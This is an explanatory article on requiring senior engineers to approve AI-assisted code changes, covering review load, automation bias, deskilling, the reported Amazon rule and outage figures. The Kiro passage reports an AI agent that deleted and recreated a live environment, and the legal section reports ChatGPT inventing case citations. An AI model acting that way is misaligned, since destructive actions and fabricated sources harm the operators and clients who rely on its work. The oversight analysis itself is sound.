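# Senior sign-off on AI work and the supply of future experts

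## What a senior sign-off rule is and what it is meant to prevent

A senior sign-off rule, also called seniority-gated approval, requires an experienced person (the approver) to approve AI-produced or AI-assisted work before it takes effect. A hospital might require a consultant radiologist to sign an AI-drafted scan report, or a law firm might require a partner to sign an AI-drafted brief. Most of the direct evidence comes from software, where the work is usually a change to a program and where Amazon reportedly adopted such a rule.

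A senior sign-off rule is a strict version of a more common requirement, that people oversee AI systems or check their output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to have people oversee high-risk AI systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, observes that guidelines for deploying AI commonly ask for a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. An engineering checklist from the UK Home Office requires a human to review and approve AI-assisted output before it reaches production, the live system that people use, but the reviewer doesn't have to be senior. A senior sign-off rule does require a senior reviewer, on the assumption that experience affects how many errors the check catches. The rule is meant to prevent escaped errors, which are harmful errors that an approver passes and that then take effect.

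### One change, from request to release

Suppose that an online shop's checkout fails whenever the company that handles its card payments is slow to answer. A junior developer takes on the fix and gives it to an AI coding agent, a program that can read the shop's code, edit it and run tests. The agent adds a retry, which sends the payment again if no answer comes within five seconds. It also writes tests, which pass. The author of a change is whoever submits it, whether or not an AI wrote it, so the developer is the author of this one.

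Someone who uses AI to write code should read it before anyone else has to. The AI coding policy of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires authors to review and understand everything they send, whether or not they used AI tools. They should also be able to answer reviewers' questions about it.

She then opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the software and submits it for review before anyone merges it. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes the stages. The author works on a branch, an isolated copy of the code, and records the change in steps called commits. The pull request shows the description, line-by-line differences, discussion and results of automated checks in one place. When the required reviews and checks are complete, someone merges the change into the main code, and the shop releases it to customers.

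Code review happens after a change is opened and before it is merged. Google, which reviews nearly every change to its code, defines it as review by someone other than the author, often before the code enters the codebase. Reviewers comment and the author revises, sometimes over several rounds. Approval at Google has three parts, though one reviewer often handles them all at once. Another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what the author claims, and marks it "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase, perhaps a technical lead, confirms that the change belongs there and that the team can maintain it. Someone trained in the programming language's conventions checks the style. An intern's change therefore needs an owner's approval, while a lead who owns the code needs only a colleague's. This is close to a senior sign-off rule, except that it covers all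 code, not just code from an AI.

The approver must approve the pull request before it can be merged, and is usually the last person to look at it. In the shop's case, the tests pass and the code reads well. But an approver who has dealt with the payment company for years would ask what happens if the company took the money the first time and only its reply was late, because then the customer pays twice.

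Code-hosting services can enforce a sign-off rule in software. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who has Copilot, GitHub's AI agent, write a pull request cannot give one of its required approvals, so someone else must. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's own approval count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators choose which files it covers. When it is on, a rule that requires only one approval no longer guarantees that a person reviewed the change.

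### The case for the rule and the case against it

Supporters of the rule have mistakes like the double charge in mind. AI-written code can look right and pass its tests while relying on a wrong assumption about the system around it, and someone who has watched that system fail knows where to look. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For AI-authored changes, 55.2% named their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-authored ones. They also gave less weight to test coverage when the change was AI-authored. If they could not resolve their doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

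If approval depends more on the reviewer's own reasoning, the choice of reviewer presumably matters more. This is an inference, because the respondents reported how they judge changes, and their answers cannot show whether senior people catch more errors than others do.

The other argument for the rule is that it makes a person accountable for the change. Of the same respondents, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. Nobody can usefully hold a coding agent responsible for a double charge. A named approver must explain the decision to managers and customers, and so has a reason to read the change carefully.

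However, the rule concentrates review work on a few senior people. AI tools reduce the work of producing a change, but not necessarily the work of checking it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines this mismatch with the same survey. It uses the term "reviewability debt" for the rationale, testing and ownership that a reviewer has to supply when the author has not. It also cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The review load, meaning the hours approvers must spend checking submitted work, can therefore grow faster than the number of changes.

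Review can become a formality when submissions persistently exceed reviewers' capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* gives conditions under which this happens: reviewers or their organisation answer for the errors, review capacity is limited and slow to grow, and an open population of submitters can easily expand its output. An employer with a sign-off rule will usually meet the first two conditions. It has more control over the third than an open-source project does, because it can tell its own staff to submit less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a related point about AI research, where the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow.

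There is already some evidence that AI work gets little review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that did occur. When people took part, they were often steering the agent rather than evaluating its work independently. Many of those projects presumably didn't require sign-off, so the finding is better evidence of what happens without a sign-off rule than with one.

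A sign-off that is only a formality is worse than none if people trust it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that oversight can become symbolic, create an illusion of control, and make individual overseers scapegoats for failures caused by designers or managers. This weakens the argument from answerability, because holding an approver responsible improves the work only if she has the time to find the fault and the authority to refuse the change. Without both, the rule assigns blame but doesn't correct the error.

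The last objection is that juniors and seniors both get less practice if juniors mostly pass along what an agent produced and seniors mostly approve it. People become good at judging code largely by writing it and having others critique it. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI systems may undermine the expertise people need to oversee them. Some employees at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have the same worry about the deeper skills behind writing and critiquing code.

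### Inattention and lost skill

Four terms describe how a person ends up unable to catch an error, or fails to catch one that was within reach.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. Someone whose spell-checker catches nearly everything stops rereading messages, and sends "we can now come" instead of "we can not come". Automation bias means following an automated system's suggestion against other available evidence, as when a driver obeys the satnav and drives past a "road closed" sign. In the shop's case, a complacent approver skims the retry because the agent's last fifty changes were fine. An approver with automation bias notices that a late answer might mean a second charge, but trusts the agent's confident description and approves the change.

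*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental literature by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they often do for a senior engineer. The review found both effects in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This is a problem for a rule that relies on seniority, because an approver's experience gives her more knowledge of payment systems but does not keep her attentive through hundreds of changes.

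Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. For example, someone who once knew a city's streets may be unable to cross town without a satnav after following one for ten years. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the work that would have taught it. In *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen (2026) compares never-skilling among trainee doctors to learning to drive with autopilot constantly on. Deskilling can erode the skills of an organisation's current approvers, while never-skilling can leave it without qualified people to replace them.

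Either problem can stay hidden while the tool is running. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that how well people perform with assistance is an unreliable guide to what they have learned, since the effort that an aid removes may be the effort that makes learning last. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports that there are few data on how common the two problems are and that studies seem to contradict one another, with endoscopists doing slightly worse after a period of AI assistance and radiology residents making fewer errors.

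### Counting the errors that escape

A simple relation ties the rule's purpose to things that an organisation can estimate:

escaped errors = volume × harmful-error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Volume is the number of changes that authors submit in a period. The harmful-error rate is the share of those changes that contain a harmful error, assuming for simplicity that no change contains more than one. The detection rate is the share of these errors that approvers catch.

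In a hypothetical department, staff submit 200 changes a week, 5% of them harmful, and approvers catch 80% of the harmful ones. Approvers therefore stop eight of the ten harmful changes and miss two. If AI tools raise the volume to 600 while the detection rate falls to 60%, approvers stop 18 of 30 harmful changes and miss 12. The higher volume alone would raise the number missed from two to six, and the lower detection rate alone would raise it to four.

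| Changes a week | Detection rate | Harmful changes submitted | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 600 | 80% | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 200 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 600 | 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |

Escaped errors rise sixfold, although the AI's work is no worse per change than before. Tripling the volume triples them, and they double again because approvers now miss 40% of harmful changes instead of 20%. To get back to two escapes a week at 600 changes, approvers would have to catch 28 of the 30 harmful ones, or about 93%. If they still caught only 60%, authors and automated tests would have to cut the harmful-error rate from 5% to roughly 0.8% before changes reach the approver.

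The number of errors that approvers catch also rises, from 8 in the first row to 18 in the last. A manager who judged the rule by that number would conclude that it was working better than ever.

The relation counts a double charge to one customer the same as a double charge to every customer, so an organisation that cares about severity has to weight the errors or run the sum separately for its riskiest systems. It also assumes that volume doesn't affect detection, but it probably does, because an approver with three times the changes and the same hours has a third of the time for each. Even so, it shows that a sign-off rule needs to raise the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that regulators should state oversight requirements as measurable performance, such as detection rates, rather than as staffing requirements. "A senior must approve" is a staffing requirement,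 and an organisation can comply with it fully whether its approvers catch 80% of errors or 5%.

### This month's errors and the approvers of ten years on

The calculation covers a week or a month and assumes a fixed supply of approvers. Over ten years, that supply depends on the expertise pipeline, which is the hiring, practice and promotion by which juniors become experts. At Google, engineers who become particularly proficient in an area of the code often become its owners and then review other engineers' changes. Learning and reviewing are parts of one process there, and each generation of approvers starts by writing code.

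A senior sign-off rule can reduce the number of errors that escape review this month and still damage the process by which juniors become seniors. Seniors who spend hours clearing a review queue have less time to explain things to juniors. A manager who has AI agents to write code and seniors to check it may also decide to save money by cutting junior posts. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a firm which cuts junior hiring for several years will later have fewer people with mature judgement and knowledge of its systems. The firm still needs experienced people, so it relies more on its existing seniors as it stops producing new ones. Practitioners in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a study of supervision in AI-assisted software work, said the architectural and contextual judgement that oversight requires was already in short supply.

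The damage is not inevitable. An author whose approver asks about the late answer learns something about payments that no test would have taught her, provided she understands the code well enough to follow the question. AI reviewers may also be good enough in ten years that few human approvers are needed, and GitHub's new setting is a small step in that direction. Training approvers who turn out not to be needed wastes some money, but an organisation that counts on AI reviewers and is wrong cannot correct the mistake quickly, because it takes years to turn a new hire into someone who would spot the double charge.

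In the earlier example of 200 changes a week, 5% of them harmful, approvers who catch 80% of the harmful changes let two through each week. If the bet goes wrong and their less practised successors catch only 60%, four get through, even though the volume hasn't risen and the AI hasn't got worse. The weekly counts in the years between could have looked fine because the original approvers were still there to keep them low.

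## Choosing which AI work needs approval and who may approve it

Anyone writing a senior sign-off rule has to decide which changes need approval, who may approve them, and who is responsible if a change goes wrong. Amazon is the best-known example of an organisation facing these choices, although it denies adopting the rule that made the case famous.

### Amazon in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in the first week of March 2026. NDTV described two of them, citing a Business Insider report on internal Amazon documents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, it lost 6.3 million orders. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the 5 March outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices.

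The Financial Times reported Amazon's sign-off rule in an article that appeared in Ars Technica on 10 March as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The newspaper had seen a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the business, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The rule reportedly came in an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce services. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Treadwell wrote that the meeting would introduce further guardrails on AI use, including a requirement that a more senior engineer sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

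Amazon denied this in a public statement, which Quinn (2026) dates to 11 March in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

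Business Insider and CNBC, both working from internal documents, instead described temporary safety practices that added "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. According to Business Insider, as relayed by NDTV, this was a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review a change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that applied Amazon's central reliability rules. These requirements depend on which system an engineer is changing and don't mention the engineer's grade or whether AI helped.

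The three accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon may have planned a sign-off rule for AI-assisted work and then settled on the reset, or the Financial Times report may have been based on the reset itself. Amazon also gave a narrower denial to a trade magazine. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, the company denies requiring senior sign-off on "every AI-assisted change" by junior and mid-level engineers. That is consistent with a two-person review of changes to 335 systems, whether a person or AI wrote them. The senior sign-off rule is therefore best treated as a reported plan, though some later commentary treats it as fact. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, says that Amazon introduced additional senior reviews for AI-assisted changes.

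Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions, but doesn't say which ones. A deletion is also disputed. The newspaper reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted from an internal document before the meeting, and Roytburg says the newspaper had viewed both versions. Someone may have removed the reference because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

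The 90-day reset began in mid-March and would have ended in June, but neither Amazon nor the press seems to have reported whether outages fell or whether the two-person review continued. Treadwell had also promised "more durable solutions" in parallel, combining fixed rules with AI agents. In October, Terkowitz (2026) told Amazon's engineers in a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, that AI would be at the centre of software engineering and that long-term outcomes were the best measure of their work. So Amazon did not retreat from AI, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the extra friction prevented any outages.

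The reported causes are more useful for writing a rule. According to the documents behind the Business Insider report, the 5 March outage followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. An extra approval requirement would not have stopped it unless software also prevented engineers from skipping the process. In the one incident where Amazon acknowledges a role for AI, the tool gave advice but wrote no code, so a rule for AI-written code would not have covered it. A rule for all AI-assisted work would have covered it only if the engineer had declared that the idea came from an AI tool.

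### The Kiro incident

An earlier failure raises a different problem, because the AI reportedly acted directly on a running system. In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending went down in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people described a 13-hour interruption in mainland China. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

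Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both explanations of the December outage can be true, since an agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it. Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, the only new approval requirement in this story that Amazon itself announced. The need for review depends on what a person or tool could damage, and the reviewer is a peer. The requirement also covers agents that act directly on the live system, which a rule about pull requests would miss because these agents may never open one.

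### AI use, grade or damage as the trigger

The rule the Financial Times reported combined two triggers, AI use and the author's grade. The reset used the damage an error could do as its trigger.

An organisation worried about AI has a reason to require senior approval whenever AI is used. Someone who wrote a change by hand has had to think about each line, whereas someone who accepted one from an agent may not have. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues also wanted different evidence before approving AI-authored changes. But the rule stops being selective once most work involves AI. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the rule would send nearly everything there to a senior.

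Requiring approval for AI-assisted work also depends on developers being honest about their AI use. A finished change doesn't reliably show whether the developer typed it, accepted it from autocomplete or retyped a chatbot's suggestion, and if declaring AI use means waiting a day for a senior, some people will stop declaring it. The definition of "AI-assisted" would need regular revision too. Terkowitz gives a similar reason for keeping AI out of Amazon's description of the engineer's role, saying that any definition of good AI practice written now would probably look outdated within a year. AI use should still trigger approval, however, where an agent acts or submits work before any person has read it.

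The author's grade is easier to check, because the organisation already records it. Juniors are also less likely to know how a system has failed before, and a senior's comments can teach them. But grade is a poor guide to how well someone knows a particular system. An engineer with fifteen years' experience who joined the payments team last month may know less about late responses from the payment company than a mid-level colleague who has been on the team for three years. A rule based on grade also exempts seniors, who make mistakes with AI too. In Johnson v. Dunn, which a federal court in Alabama decided in July 2025, the invented legal citations came from a law firm partner who took them from ChatGPT without checking them.

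A trigger based on possible damage applies whether a person or an AI wrote the change, so nobody has to declare which. Its weakness is that someone must judge the possible damage in advance. In the earlier online shop example, a retry added to the payment code would need approval because payments are on the critical list. The same retry added to a shared networking library might not, even though the payment code uses that library and customers would still be charged twice. The list therefore has to include the components that critical systems depend on, and someone has to keep it up to date.

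### 270 approvals or 60

Suppose a company's engineers submit 500 changes a week. AI assists with 90% of them, and junior or mid-level engineers submit 60% of those AI-assisted changes. If seniors must approve all AI-assisted changes from junior and mid-level engineers, they review 500 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 270 changes a week. If approval instead depends on how much damage a change could do, and 12% of all changes touch critical systems, seniors review 500 × 0.12 = 60.

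The smaller group of changes leaves out fewer of the critical ones than the larger group does. The larger group, selected by AI use and grade, contains 54% of all changes. If AI use and junior authorship are as common on critical systems as elsewhere, it includes about 32 of the 60 critical changes and misses about 28.

| Changes that need approval | Approvals a week | On critical systems | On other systems | Critical changes missed |
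|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-assisted | 450 | 54 | 396 | 6 |
| AI-assisted, by junior or mid-level authors | 270 | 32 | 238 | 28 |
| All on critical systems | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-assisted, on critical systems | 54 | 54 | 0 | 6 |

The last row is close to Wharton's recommendation of senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customer experience. At this level of AI use, this rule requires only six fewer approvals a week than covering every critical change, and authors would again have to declare their use of AI.

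The broader rule, based on AI use and grade, stops more errors than the rule based on damage, but fewer of those on critical systems. If 5% of changes contain a harmful error and approvers catch 80% of those, the broader rule stops about 10.8 errors a week, of which 1.3 are on critical systems. The damage rule stops 2.4, all on critical systems. That is 1.1 more critical errors each week and 9.5 fewer ordinary ones, so the damage rule prevents more harm if a critical error does more than about nine times as much harm as an ordinary one (9.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 8.6).

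This assumes that everyone's changes are equally likely to be harmful. If AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level authors were twice as likely to be harmful as the rest, the threshold would rise to about 17. That still isn't high for an online shop, where errors can range from a misaligned button to a checkout outage. Amazon's two outages both affected checkout, but it reportedly lost more than fifty times as many orders in one as in the other. The calculation also assumes that approvers are as careful with 270 changes as with 60, which favors the broader rule.

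The 440 changes outside the damage rule would still go through automated tests and ordinary review by a colleague. If a company had neither, the case for a broader rule would be much stronger.

### Sorting changes by risk

AWS guidance sorts AI agents' actions into three tiers by impact and how easily they can be reversed: those an agent may take on its own, those it must tell a person about, and those that need approval first. In an online shop, for example, an agent might correct a typo on a help page on its own, restart a test server and tell someone, and wait for approval before changing the payment code. AWS also recommends a time limit on approval requests and a route to another reviewer, so that one person's absence doesn't block the work.

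Whether the effects of a change can be reversed is a separate consideration. The shop can remove a faulty retry within minutes, but by then it may have charged thousands of customers twice, and removing the code doesn't return their money. This is true regardless of who writes the change or how long it is.

The Claude Code team sorts its pull requests automatically, according to Wang. Claude runs tests before a pull request is opened, and AI reviewers then look for bugs and security problems. Unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's own employees use new features before customers do, and the team can switch off or reverse a change quickly. The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human involved, who can be the author,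 without any increase in reversals or incidents.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but the total number of reversals may still have risen. If merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been a fifth more reversals. Reversals also exclude errors that nobody has noticed. The team used several layers of checking, so the figures can't show how much the classifier contributed, and Anthropic sells the tool that does the reviewing.

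Duolingo, the language-learning company, has a similar system, in which a bot assesses the risk of each pull request. According to Deitke's conference talk *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026), the time to merge fell from 18 hours to 12 without an increase in defects. Like Anthropic's figures, these come from the company that built the system.

If a classifier wrongly rates a change as safe, the change skips a human check it needed. A cautious arrangement is for people to list the systems that always need approval, and for the classifier to be able to require approval for other changes but not waive it for those systems. Any change to the shop's payment code would then need an approver, even a five-line retry that the classifier rated harmless.

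### Rank or knowledge of the system

The reported Amazon rule based approval authority on rank. Rank is easy to verify, and senior engineers can usually refuse a change without worrying about the author's reaction. They have also usually seen more kinds of failure. But the fault in the retry is visible mainly to someone who knows how this payment company behaves, and a principal engineer from the search team may not know this.

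The alternative is to choose approvers who have shown competence on the relevant system. Google's code owners, described earlier, are an example. Anthropic advises teams that adopt AI review to require a code owner's approval before a merge. An owner is often senior but needn't be. Ownership can become outdated if people keep the title after moving to other work. Instead of relying on the title, the organisation could ask for recent evidence of competence, such as changes the person has made to the system, failures they have helped to fix and errors they have found in others' work. It could let the approval right lapse after a year without such evidence.

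Few studies seem to compare the two kinds of approver directly, so the case for choosing approvers by competence rests mostly on the nature of the errors. Choosing by competence can also reveal a shortage of qualified approvers. If the shop lists the people who have shown that they understand the payment system, it may find only one, which it would not have learned from a list of its twenty senior engineers.

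Approvers need the authority to refuse a change as well as the competence to judge it. A mid-level approver who knows the payment system best must be able to refuse a director's change the day before a sale. The rule can bar anyone from overruling a refusal alone and send disagreements to a named senior person, who must record the reason for the decision. The organization can then choose reviewers for their knowledge of the system and rely on seniority only to settle disputes.

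### One approver or two

The reset reportedly required two reviewers, and the Claude Code team's classifier can also request two. The benefit depends on how much the second reviewer catches that the first one misses.

If 5% of the 60 critical changes each week contain a harmful error, there are three such errors a week. One approver who catches 80% of them misses 0.6 a week, or about 31 a year. A second approver who independently caught 80% of the remainder would raise the share caught to 96% and reduce the misses to about six a year. But two people with the same background tend to miss the same errors, and each may read less carefully because the other is also checking. If the second approver caught only 30% of the errors the first missed, the two would catch 86% and miss about 22 a year.

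Both cases require 120 approvals a week, fewer than half of the 270 needed from single approvers under the rule based on AI use and grade. Two approvers are more useful if they know different things. For the retry, one might know the payment company and the other might know how the shop records orders. It also helps if each records a decision before seeing the other's.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

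The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight but does not mention seniority. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

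A rule that requires only a senior's approval doesn't ensure any of the qualities Article 26 calls for, except perhaps authority. A consultant with thirty years' experience but no training in how an AI triage tool fails would satisfy the rule but could fall short of Article 26. The rule would also exclude a trained mid-level employee with the power to reject the output, even though that person could meet the Article's standard.

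Article 14 of the Act also requires at least two competent, trained and authorised people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. The requirement is based on the kind of use and the harm a false match could do to someone.

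These duties cover high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. An agent that writes code for an online shop would not normally count as high-risk. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation that uses a high-risk system should check the amended Act to see which date applies.

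### Who answers for approved work

GitHub holds that the developer who merges code is accountable for it, even when an AI wrote part of it. This makes it clear who is responsible in a small team, but in a larger one the author, the approver and the person who merges may be three different people, and each can assume that another checked the code.

Courts have had to decide what a signature means on work done with AI. In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several cases. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, read the document for style and flow but did not look up the cases.

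In June 2023 the court held that LoDuca had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who presents a filing vouches for it after a reasonable inquiry. He had not read any of the cited cases or otherwise checked the law himself, and the court held that trusting an experienced colleague was not a substitute for doing so. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but said that lawyers must still ensure their filings are accurate. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because they had stood by the invented cases after others questioned them.

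LoDuca was the approver because he had the formal right to sign, and he checked what was easy. A senior engineer can also check what is easy, by reading a change for style and trusting the tests. A sign-off rule should therefore say what approval certifies, much as an engineer's seal does on a drawing. For the retry, the approver might have to confirm that she has traced what happens when the payment company's response arrives late. The author would still be responsible for understanding the change and describing it truthfully.

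Managers have to answer for the conditions in which both of them work. Quinn criticises Amazon for blaming its engineers and defending its AI tools after the two sets of incidents, while laying off the people who would have to do the extra reviewing. Amazon also said in its statement on the March outages that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have, which no approver controls. If the shop gives an agent permission to delete its payment database, the person who granted the permission should answer for the result, even if a senior engineer approved the agent's code.

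## Matching the volume of AI work to the hours reviewers have

In the earlier example of 500 changes a week, seniors had to approve 270 under a rule based on AI use and grade, or 60 under a rule based on possible damage. Whether they can review either number properly depends on how many hours they have.

### A queue with four approvers

Suppose four seniors each spend 8 hours a week on reviews, and a careful review takes 30 minutes on average. Their combined 32 hours are enough to review 64 changes a week. They could handle 60, but authors would wait a long time for approval. Changes arrive irregularly and some take much longer to review than others, so a backlog forms, and seniors with room for only four extra changes a week are slow to clear it.

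The simplest model from queueing theory treats the four seniors as a single server working through one line. It assumes that changes arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). The mean time from submission to approval is then

mean time to approval = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

At 48 changes a week, this is 1 ÷ (64 − 48), or a sixteenth of a week (2.5 working hours). At 60, it is a quarter of a week (10 working hours), so a 25% rise in submissions makes the wait four times as long. Multiplying the wait by the arrival rate gives the average number of changes waiting or under review.

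| Changes a week | Share of review hours needed | Mean time to approval | Waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50% | 1.25 working hours | 1 |
| 48 | 75% | 2.5 working hours | 3 |
| 56 | 88% | 5 working hours | 7 |
| 60 | 94% | 10 working hours | 15 |
| 63 | 98% | 40 working hours | 63 |
| 270 | 422% | no steady state | grows by 206 a week |

At 270 changes a week, the review queue never stops growing. The approvers could keep up only by cutting the average review to about 7 minutes. Careful reviews would take 135 hours a week, which would require 17 seniors each spending 8 hours a week on reviews.

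The narrower rule barely works at 60 changes. If the average review took 32 minutes instead of 30, the approvers would have no spare capacity. If one of them took a week's holiday, about 12 changes would pile up, and the team would need about three weeks to catch up. If each change needed two approvers, the workload would be almost twice what the four can handle.

The model also assumes that any of the four approvers can review any change. If the company chooses approvers for their knowledge of particular systems, each may have a separate line. If each line receives 15 changes and has capacity for 16, the mean time to approval is a week, compared with 10 hours for the shared line. So it's worth having at least two people who can approve changes to each system, even if one could handle the volume alone.

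### How fast the volume is growing

A company whose reviewers can just about keep up with AI work today may soon fall behind. Anthropic disclosed in a share-sale filing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Few companies are likely to match that, and lines of code are a poor measure of review work because a reviewer can skim a thousand generated lines of test data.

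Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change submitted by a person roughly doubled in size in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in number to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

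The most detailed record is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. If the four seniors' load doubled from 48 changes a week to 96, it would be 50% more than they can review.

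The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that engineers had to reverse did not rise, which counts against the view that overload quickly leads to bad releases. But He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because code that isn't reversed can still be hard to maintain.

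Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-authored pull requests with no human review on public GitHub projects fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. They warn that some trends in this kind of data reverse under other reasonable choices, such as whether to count the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer. A senior sign-off rule needs a reviewer other than the author, so their more favourable counts may not apply to it.

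### Experienced developers and the 2021 Copilot preview

The extra reviewing may fall mainly on experienced people. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, using the first release of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a developer typed. GitHub opened a limited preview in June 2021 and endorsed Copilot for Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go, but not for other common languages such as Java, C# and C++.

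The Tilburg University researchers studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft, whose contributors were more likely than most to have access to Copilot. They measured how activity changed after the preview in projects that used the endorsed languages, then subtracted the change over the same months in projects that used other languages. This method, called difference-in-differences, isolates Copilot's effect if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The data covered 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors from July 2020 to July 2022.

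Projects in the endorsed languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison predicted. Their pull requests also needed 2.4% more revisions after submission. Core developers, defined as the quarter who had made the most commits before the preview, made 19% fewer commits and did 6.5% more reviews. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people produce more and left the experts with more to check.

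The fall in core developers' commits is statistically strong, but the rise in their reviews is not. The 95% confidence interval for reviews runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%. The estimated rise is also small, since 6.5% more than the previous average of 166 reviews a year is about one extra review a month. The paper's estimate of the loss is 164 commits a year, and about ten extra reviews could hardly have displaced that many unless each took days.

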